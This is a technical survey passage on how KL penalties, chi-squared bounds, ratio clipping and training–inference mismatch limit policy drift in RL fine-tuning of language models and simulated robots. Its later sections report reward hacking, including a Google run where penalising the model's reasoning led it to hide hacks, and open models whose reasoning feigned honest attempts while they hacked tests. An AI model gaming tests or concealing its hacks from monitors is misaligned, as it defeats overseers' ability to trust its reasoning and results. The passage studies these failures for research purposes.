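Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. The distribution of Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for those sequences were ambiguous.

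Samples of this size provide little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the construction above relies on much rarer ones. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran an algorithm that searches for high-scoring token sequences. The highest-scoring sequence it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. This is reassuring for these two models, although the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

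A checker that awards 0 or 1 rules out this failure, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail, but it can still reward the wrong thing. Over-optimisation of reward models occurs in experiments. Because the tails of the rewards look light, Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and utility causes it.

### Staying close to an imitator

A KL penalty is also limited by its reference policy, which is usually a model trained to imitate people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a policy can stay close to that model without staying close to the people the model imitates.

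Suppose the people never take a certain action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. The KL from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is nearly perfect by the standard of imitation training. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL to the imitator, but its KL to the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

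The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the human data and gives a program of $L$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-L}$. Any program that predicts the people well can be modified to behave identically until an event that has never happened, then pursue near-maximal reward. If the modification adds $\Delta$ bits of code, the new program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. This ratio does not fall as the imitator sees more data, because both programs make the same predictions until the event. Once the event occurs, a reinforcement-learning agent can follow the reward-seeking program for the rest of its existence at a total KL of at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats.

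If the extra code is 100 bits long, the total divergence from the change is 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens. The calculation has the same form as the one for a one-in-a-million harm, where 13.8 nats made the harm certain. Here, the imitator's own uncertainty determines the initial rate, however safe the people it imitates were.

More human data barely helps. It only makes unprecedented events more complex to describe, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

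No real network is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a dialogue, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The software enforced a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode, with the unmodified model as the reference policy.

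The agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The agents used most of their divergence budget on the first few silences. After those, the reference policy assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, chose the unmodified teacher over the agents with a 10-nat budget in 85% of comparisons and over those with a 20-nat budget in 89%.

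Within a divergence of ten nats, an agent can always show a behaviour that the reference policy shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers are silent that often, so the agents had probably diverged further from people's behaviour than from the imitator's. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can amplify simple behaviours that an imitator fails to rule out, but it does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple, because silence scored well only under this reward.

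Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the data and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. For example, if three explanations give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. As long as the set includes the true explanation of the people's behavior, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any policy whose KL divergence from the imitator is within a given budget is then also within that budget when measured against the people's behavior.

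The probabilities may now add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. The cubes of these probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare. But a rate that falls slightly faster than $t^{-1/3}$ meets this condition and could still be around 1% after a million steps. Nobody has a tractable version of this imitator either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible.

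### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

Both failures occur because KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a policy can raise a tiny probability enormously while adding little to KL. Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. In the table of heavy-tailed examples, the first policy has a chi-squared divergence of about 90,000, and the second has one of about 90 million, although its KL is 500 times smaller.

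If rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise in average reward to $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For the t-distribution above, a chi-squared of 0.01 allows a rise of at most 0.17. The limit also constrains imitators, since with a chi-squared of 1, a behaviour that starts with a probability of one in 22,000 can reach at most about 0.7%.

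Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, reply to Kwa and colleagues with a theorem for Rényi divergences, a family that includes $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. Limiting such a divergence to any fixed value keeps the average reward finite, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem assumes tails no heavier than $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$ and $K$, up to a constant factor. This excludes the t-distribution, which the simpler Cauchy–Schwarz bound covers. Their bound also doesn't shrink to zero as the change in the policy does.

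Common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues had to make the rewards in their experiments heavy-tailed artificially, for instance by raising scores to the eighth power while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the relation between the trained reward and a stronger reward model's score became erratic, and higher-order Rényi penalties made it smoother. But the theorem only limits how far the trained reward can rise, which does not guarantee any true improvement if that reward is flawed.

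### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues do obtain such a guarantee. They assume that the trained reward, or proxy, has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. Let $P$ be the gain in the proxy and $G$ the gain in the true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

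The proof subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the proxy, with both in standard units. The difference has variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy, so by Cauchy–Schwarz its average can change by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 0.25$, this bound is 0.3, so if the proxy rises by 0.4, the true reward must rise by at least $(0.4-0.3)/0.8 = 0.125$ standard deviations.

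Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead computed the worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation:

$$G \;\ge\; rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

This raises the guaranteed gain in the example to 0.14. However, both bounds are positive under the same condition, $P > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the sharper one never guarantees an improvement when the other doesn't. Since $P$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, the proxy gain must be more than 60% of its maximum for either bound to be positive when $r = 0.8$, and more than 87% when $r = 0.5$.

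Sometimes no policy can satisfy this condition. In a counterexample by Laidlaw and colleagues, one of two prompts appears two-thirds of the time, and the reference policy answers it well or badly with equal probability. The true reward is 1 for the good answer, −1 for the bad one and 0 for the other prompt. The proxy reward is 1 for the good answer, 0 for the bad one and −1 for the other prompt, so the correlation is 0.5. Always giving the good answer improves the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the first bound guarantees only that it falls by no more than 0.60, and the sharper bound by no more than 0.41. Much of the proxy's variation comes from which prompt appears, which the policy cannot control.

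The condition is much harder to meet for long responses, because the divergence is measured over the complete response and grows with its length. In the earlier calculation, 4,096 tokens at a KL of 0.0001 nats per token gave a chi-squared of about 1.3. With $r = 0.8$, the proxy would have to rise by 0.68 standard deviations before the bound proved anything, and by 36 standard deviations if the KL were 0.001 nats per token.

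The correlation is also unknown unless someone can measure the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's responses. Liu and colleagues note that the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad for behavior that the reference policy never produces. Strictly, this case doesn't arise for a language model, which gives every response some probability, but a sample of ordinary responses provides almost no information about very rare ones.

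In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty scored 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a small difference given that the KL results varied by 0.27 between runs. Both penalty strengths were chosen using the true reward, which a developer would not normally have.

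### Learning from comparisons

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, studied a different source of error, a limited number of human comparisons. They started from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons but has the same optimum as training against a reward model with a KL penalty. Their method, χPO, adds the probability ratio to its logarithm in DPO's formula, which amounts to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the KL optimum can make a response about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was before training. The mixed penalty caps this factor at roughly $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the two factors are about 22,000 and 11.

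In one example from Huang and colleagues, a safe response has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare responses, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000, have rewards of 1 and 0, and all other responses have a reward of 0. With 1,000 comparisons, about one dataset in seven contains neither rare response, so the fitted reward may favor the wrong one. If it does, the KL optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ gives the bad rare response 96% of the time, and the true reward falls from the reference policy's 0.25 to 0.02. The optimum under the mixed penalty gives that response 0.5% of the time and has a true reward of 0.497. Raising $\beta$ to 0.15 would bring the KL optimum's true reward up to 0.47, so the failure is partly due to tuning. But Huang and colleagues prove that the remaining gap closes far more slowly under KL than under the mixed penalty as data accumulates.

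Their theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. With a suitable $\beta$ and $n$ comparisons, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\, e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{(1+\chi^2)\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $J$ is the true reward, $\chi^2$ is the divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference policy, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, and $V_{\max}$ limits the differences in reward that those policies imply. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. If $\pi^*$ is the reference policy, chi-squared is zero, so with enough data training cannot make the true reward much worse than it was.

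A language model would need a very large number of comparisons for this bound to be useful. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. With 100,000 comparisons, the square-root term alone exceeds 300. A finer measure of complexity than counting policies could reduce this term, but the factor $e^{2R}$ would remain.

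The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, which may be circular, no algorithm can achieve such a guarantee from a fixed dataset.

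χPO and DPO were each used to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. At a standard setting, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the error. With $\beta = 0.005$ and four passes, χPO still won 51.6%, while DPO won 0.5%. Some of that gap arises because the same $\beta$ is a much stronger penalty in χPO, which also kept the model closer to the reference policy in KL.

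## What large training systems enforce in practice

The theorems compare the policy that generated the responses with the policy in training. In a real system, two separate programs compute these policies. An inference engine such as vLLM generates text as fast as possible, and a training engine such as FSDP computes the gradients. At the start of a round both hold the same weights, so every importance ratio should be exactly 1. But the two programs compute different probabilities for the same tokens, which engineers call training–inference mismatch.

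### Where the mismatch comes from

Rounding causes part of the difference between the inference and training engines' results. Most systems run language models in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003, rounding after each step. If it starts from 1, both additions round back to 1. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. Inference and training engines use different low-level routines, which add numbers in different orders. In some routines, the order also depends on how many requests the chip is processing at once.

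*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) illustrates the mismatch with one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model. The inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights, the training engine's most likely token after "states" was a colon followed by a line break. The two engines agreed closely on most of the other tokens. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose post brought the problem to wide attention, found tokens with a probability of 1 in the inference engine vLLM and 0 in the training framework FSDP.

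The mismatch also depends on the hardware. The blog post *LLM-RL Training Stability* gives typical KL divergences between the two engines of 0.0005 to 0.001 on Nvidia's H20 chips, 0.001 to 0.01 on the L20 and 0.01 to 1 on the A100. If these are per-token figures, even 0.001 nats adds up to about 4 nats over a response of 4,096 tokens. The improvement bounds were already vacuous at a tenth of that, so on most of this hardware the mismatch alone makes them vacuous before any training has taken place.

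Mixture-of-experts models add larger differences between the two programs' probabilities. In the routing example from Li and colleagues, a token's probability is 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other, a factor of about 900. Routing also changes as the model learns. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a single gradient update changed roughly 10% of the experts that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model used for the same response.

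The remaining source is stale weights. Many systems generate responses and train at the same time to keep their chips busy, so some responses come from weights several updates old. This is real policy movement, which PPO's clipping was designed to handle.

### Which ratio the software clips

Write $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ for the training engine's version of the policy at the weights that generated the batch, and $\mu$ for the inference engine's version. The ratio in the theorems then has two factors:

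$$\frac{\pi}{\mu} = \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{\mu}$$

Standard GRPO software clips only the first factor, as described in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). That factor is exactly 1 on the first gradient step after each round of generation, even for a token where the second factor is 900. The software therefore enforces a region around a policy that generated none of the responses.

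Clipping the full ratio is possible, but it can miss the worst cases. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.001, the training engine gives it 0.9, and the response scored badly. PPO never clips a badly scored token that has become more likely, so this one gets 900 times its usual weight in the gradient because of a rounding error. (Li and colleagues describe this case with the two probabilities the other way round. The ratio would then be about 0.001, and PPO would clip it.)

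To measure how much damage the mismatch does by itself, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduced VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The first experiments used plain policy gradients with one update per batch, so no clipping was involved. With vLLM, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it reached 0.753.

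In GRPO runs with a smaller model, VeXact held the training reward at about 0.93. With vLLM and the usual clipped ratio, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to near zero. During the first decline, the estimated KL between the new and old policies stayed close to its value in the VeXact run, even though the vLLM run was outside its trust region for hundreds of steps. The estimate used the training engine's probabilities for both policies, so it did not measure the mismatch between the training engine and vLLM.

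Using the inference engine's probabilities in the denominator did not fix training either, and the reward again fell to about 0.4. The gradient still improves the training engine's version of the policy. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of the token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantages, compared with none when using VeXact.

Users talk to the inference engine, so a theorem about the training engine's policy could hold at every step while the policy they use got worse. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that training should aim to improve the inference engine's policy.

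### Repairs

Yao and colleagues multiply each token's gradient by the neglected factor, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}/\mu$, but cap the multiplier so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the update. Several open training frameworks adopted this correction within weeks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) saw four GRPO runs with a 14-billion-parameter model collapse, including runs that took only one gradient step per batch. They therefore drop a whole response if its combined ratio is too large.

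Qi and colleagues compared these repairs on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to reach almost 100% accuracy on such problems. In one framework, uncorrected GRPO peaked at 73% and then collapsed. The capped correction peaked at 82% and collapsed later. Dropping whole responses kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy stopped rising at 95%.

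They fixed this by switching both engines to FP16, an older 16-bit format with three more bits for precision and three fewer for range than BF16. The mismatch over whole responses became about 24 times smaller, accuracy reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost vanished. This complicates comparisons between clipping rules, because the number format, which appears in none of the theorems, mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

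It is less clear whether precision is the root cause. Qi and colleagues themselves saw the mismatch grow before each collapse, which constant rounding noise would not explain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch depends on the weights training has reached, and that smaller updates suppress it. The two accounts are compatible if coarse rounding starts the problem and biased updates then move the weights to values where rounding does more harm.

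The theorems assume zero divergence at the start of each round, which requires the inference and training engines' probabilities to match exactly. Enforcing an exact match slows the system down, although DeepSeek has built faster batch-invariant routines for its V4 model (2026), which give the same result whatever else the chip is processing. In systems without an exact match, a lot depends on the default settings. In Swift, an open training framework, the mask that drops badly mismatched responses is off unless the user sets a threshold. If the inference engine's probabilities are missing, the mask uses the training engine's instead and so cannot detect the mismatch.

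### Published recipes

Developers of open-weight models have published much of what their training software enforces. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not usually disclose this information for their flagship models.

| Recipe | What it limits | Interval for the ratio | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage (2025) | Each token's ratio | −9 to 11 | Yes, $\beta = 0.001$ |
| DAPO (2025) | Each token's ratio | 0.8 to 1.28 | None |
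| CISPO, for MiniMax-M1 (2025) | Each token's weight in the gradient | Upper limit only, value not given | None |
| GSPO, from the Qwen team (2025) | Geometric mean of a response's ratios | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | Left out of the stated objective |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Each token's ratio, plus a mask on whole responses | Not given | Yes, but weak or absent for mathematics |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Each token's ratio, plus a mask on mismatched tokens | 0.8 to 1.28 | None |

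Guo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 10 for DeepSeek-R1, so the lower clipping limit is 1 − 10 = −9. Because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative, clipping never stops training from pushing a badly scored token's probability towards zero. They explain that a small $\epsilon$ cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while too large a value can make training unstable.

DAPO, an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raised only the upper clipping limit. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping applies, which makes it hard for rare but useful tokens to become more likely. The MiniMax team reported a similar problem with words such as "However" and "Wait", which often begin a correction in the middle of a solution. Its method, CISPO, caps such a token's weight but never removes its gradient. Qi and colleagues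 object that CISPO ignores the trust region completely.

PPO's ordinary clipping interval allows some changes that a safety researcher would want to prevent. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, which is still inside the interval. For the first token of a refusal, this means the model would stop refusing almost a fifth of the time. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, although it shifts only about a thousandth of the total probability.

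GSPO's interval is numerically far narrower, but it applies to the geometric mean of the per-token probability ratios, so a response of 4,096 tokens can still become about five times as likely.

The teams that dropped the KL penalty gave practical reasons. The DAPO team argued that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Mistral, a French developer, found the same with its Magistral model (2025) and did not think the penalty justified keeping a second copy of the model in memory. The GLM-5 team wanted faster improvement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the most principled argument in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves, so the penalty isn't needed to protect a fragile reward model. That is a good reason to expect the measured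 reward to be real on the training questions, but it has no bearing on how the model answers very different requests, which the penalty was also supposed to protect.

Keeping the KL penalty may not change much either. If the objective is reward minus 0.001 times KL, one extra percentage point of accuracy offsets 10 nats of divergence, and about 14 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain.

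DAPO got a high mathematics score without a penalty, so a penalty is not necessary for one. The effect of removing it is unclear from these records, because the DAPO recipe also changed the clipping interval, the choice of questions, the averaging of the loss and the treatment of overlong answers, and because teams rarely publish failed runs. Isolating the penalty's effect requires experiments that vary only the anchor.

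### When the KL penalty is not the stated one

Even a recipe that lists a KL penalty may optimise something else. Computing the exact KL at each token requires the whole vocabulary, so most software estimates it from the sampled token alone. Let $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ for that token. Three estimators are in common use:

$$k_1 = -\ln u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \ln u$$

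The averages of $k_1$ and $k_3$ over tokens sampled from $\pi$ both equal $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Engineers like $k_3$ because it is never negative and usually less noisy. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the estimator's average is right. *On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes this problem.

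The correct gradient of the KL penalty at a token is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\nabla\ln\pi$. PPO for language models traditionally produces this gradient by subtracting $k_1 = \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward, which the policy gradient multiplies by $\nabla\ln\pi$. If a programmer instead moves $k_1$ into the loss and differentiates it directly, the result is just $\nabla\ln\pi$, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise and does not keep the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

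GRPO, as published, puts $k_3$ in the loss. Differentiating it gives $(1-u)\,\nabla\ln\pi$. The 1 averages to zero as before, and the rest becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}\,\nabla\ln\pi\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\nabla\ln\pi\right] = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the KL in the opposite order. The code logs one divergence and minimises the other.

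Using the $k_3$ gradient in place of the correct one weakens the penalty on behaviours that were rare under the reference policy. Take a token that the reference policy produces once in a million times and the trained policy produces 10% of the time. The correct gradient gives each such sample a weight of $\ln(100{,}000)$, or about 11.5. The $k_3$ gradient gives it a weight of almost exactly 1, which is the most any sample can get in this direction. The weight has no limit in the other direction, and if the trained policy makes a token a thousand times less likely than it was under the reference policy, the weight is −999. The penalty therefore resists the loss of old behaviours much more strongly than the appearance of new ones, which is probably the opposite of what one would want for safety.

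Differentiating $k_2$ in the loss gives the correct gradient at each token if the samples come from the current policy, which is true only for the first mini-batch. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects both faults by multiplying $k_3$ by the importance ratio and differentiating the product, which gives the gradient of the stated KL at each token. Any KL term in the loss still treats the earlier text as fixed, so its gradient omits how the choice of a token affects the divergence later in the response.

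Putting the penalty in the reward has two side effects. Clipping a token removes the penalty's gradient along with the rest of that token's gradient. And if the software divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, the effective $\beta$ varies from question to question. It is about 2.3 times the stated value when 4 of 16 answers are correct, and about 4.1 times when 1 of 16 is correct.

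### A penalty on the wrong text

Software errors can also make the reward wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks, such as passing a test without solving the problem, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up reward hacks or by no longer mentioning them. Both changes raise the reward, so both count as improvements under an improvement theorem.

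Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth.

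A before-and-after record like this cannot identify the cause by itself, since the model might have stopped mentioning hacks because they had become routine. But Google had a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, and there mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The accidental penalty is therefore the likely cause of the drop, although the two runs were not designed as an experiment and may differ in other ways.

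A KL penalty can also cause silent hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports training runs in which open models learned to hack their tests. With a KL penalty, the models still hacked, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This is plausibly because the reference model would have written honest-looking reasoning too, so the policy can keep that reasoning without adding divergence and depart from the reference model only on the few tokens that carry out the hack.

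## Ablation experiments on simulated robots

The published recipes for language models change too many things at once for readers to tell which choice mattered. Researchers who train small simulated robots can vary one part at a time over many runs. Most of them use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a robot earns reward at each step, usually for moving forward without falling. Its tasks include Hopper (a one-legged robot), Walker2d (a two-legged robot) and Humanoid.

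### Nine details in the code

PPO usually scores higher than TRPO on these tasks, and researchers had credited PPO's clipping rule. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues tested that explanation in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). They found nine implementation details in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentions or omits, and that were missing from the TRPO code used for comparison.

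| Detail | What the PPO code does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Clips the value model's predictions around their previous values |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum |
| Initialisation | Starts from orthogonal weight matrices, scaled differently in each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training, on some tasks |
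| Reward clipping | Cuts off rewards outside a range such as −10 to 10 |
| Observation normalisation | Rescales the inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Observation clipping | Cuts off extreme inputs |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent between layers |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks the gradient if its overall length exceeds 0.5 |

Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 on/off combinations of the first four code-level optimisations, because a full ablation of all nine would have taken too much compute. For each combination, on Humanoid and Walker2d, they searched for the best learning rate and trained five agents with different random seeds. Reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each had a large effect on the final reward, and PPO reached its highest scores only with all three.

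### Swapping the step and the details

The main experiment tested PPO's clipped step and TRPO's KL-limited step, each with and without the details. Each average comes from at least 80 agents.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
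| PPO with details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Earlier comparisons were between the first row, TRPO without the details, and the fourth, PPO with them. On Humanoid, PPO leads by 220 points in that comparison. Replacing TRPO's step with PPO's adds 88 points, and then adding the details contributes the other 132. On Walker2d, PPO without the details scored slightly below TRPO, so PPO's whole lead comes from the details.

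Engstrom and colleagues summarise each task with two numbers. The first measures the effect of the algorithm. It is the larger of two absolute gaps between PPO and TRPO, one with the details and one without. The second measures the effect of the details, and is the larger of the gains that PPO and TRPO get from adding them. The two numbers are 224 and 444 on Humanoid, 242 and 557 on Walker2d, and 99 and 421 on Hopper.

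Both measures are called averages, but each is a maximum, and because they ignore the sign, they don't show that the 224-point difference favors TRPO. Real averages support the same conclusion. On Humanoid, the details add 288 points on average, while using PPO's step instead of TRPO's lowers the score by 68. The details also help TRPO much more than PPO there (444 points against 132), so their effect depends on the algorithm they are used with.

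TRPO's lead on Humanoid may be partly due to extra tuning. Engstrom and colleagues searched over combinations of implementation details for TRPO and varied its KL limit on a schedule, whereas they ran PPO in its standard configuration.

The last row of the table counts most against the idea that clipping explains PPO's success. Without clipping, PPO did about as well as the full version on Humanoid, though clearly worse on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping is not necessary for high performance. However, tuning had given the unclipped agents policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times smaller than those of full PPO. A low learning rate also keeps the policy from moving far, so it may have compensated for the lack of clipping.

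Wang, He and colleagues (2019) had found the opposite in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*. When they removed clipping, or widened the interval from ±0.2 to ±0.6, training failed on all the MuJoCo tasks they tried. They list a learning rate of 0.0003, at least four times as high as for any of the unclipped agents above, which may explain the disagreement.

### Why clipping cannot enforce its own limit

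Every importance ratio starts each round at 1, so the first gradient step is the same as with the unclipped surrogate. Its length depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the surrogate, and nothing in the objective prevents it from moving the ratios far outside the clipping interval.

Once a sample's ratio has moved too far, clipping only switches off that sample's gradient. It doesn't push the ratio back, and the other samples still move the shared weights. Wang and colleagues proved that a small enough step will move the ratio further out if the gradient of the whole objective points even partly in that direction. They checked a million samples and found that this condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum can cause the same drift because they keep moving partly in the direction of earlier steps.

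*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with two states, which a small numerical example can illustrate. A policy chooses between two actions, and the first is better than expected in both states. The policy has one adjustable number, $d$, and chooses the first action with probability $\sigma(d)$ in state $x$ and $\sigma(d/2)$ in state $y$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Initially $d = 0$, so both probabilities are 0.5.

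With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the gradient from $x$ when the action's probability there reaches 0.6, at $d = 0.41$. The probability in $y$ reaches 0.6 only at $d = 0.81$, so samples from $y$ keep raising $d$ until then. At that point, the probability in $x$ is 0.69 and the ratio is 1.38. If $y$ responded only a tenth as strongly as $x$, the ratio in $x$ would reach 1.97, almost the maximum of 2 for an action whose probability started at 0.5.

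Keeping the ratio inside the clipping interval doesn't limit KL, because PPO computes the ratio only for sampled actions. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an update changes them to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the agent sampled the first action, its ratio is 1, but KL(old ‖ new) is infinite.

For language models, *It's Not You, It's Clipping* (2025) proposes a smoothed ratio that has a gradient everywhere, but beyond the limit the gradient still points outwards.

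### Ratios far outside the limit, KL within it

Engstrom and colleagues tracked the probability ratios and the mean KL between successive policies on Humanoid. The largest ratio in a batch was consistently above 1.2 for PPO, with and without the implementation details, and TRPO's ratios also left the clipping interval. But the mean KL stayed small in all three, consistent with TRPO's limit of 0.07 nats. TRPO kept its mean KL almost exactly at that limit, and did about as well on states it had not trained on. So the practical version of TRPO does enforce its limit on the mean KL.

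Other studies measured more extreme ratios. Wang and colleagues recorded maximum ratios above 4 on all their MuJoCo tasks, and on three of those tasks more than 30% of ratios ended outside the interval. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot with a limit of ±0.1 and a falling learning rate, and still saw ratios from about 0.007 to 4.48. The range widened when they made more passes over each batch.

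The maximum ratio can be large even when the mean KL is small. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* notes that a small KL forces the ratio close to 1 for most state–action pairs, but not all. One ratio of 4 in a batch of 2,048 samples adds only about 0.0008 nats to an estimate of the mean KL.

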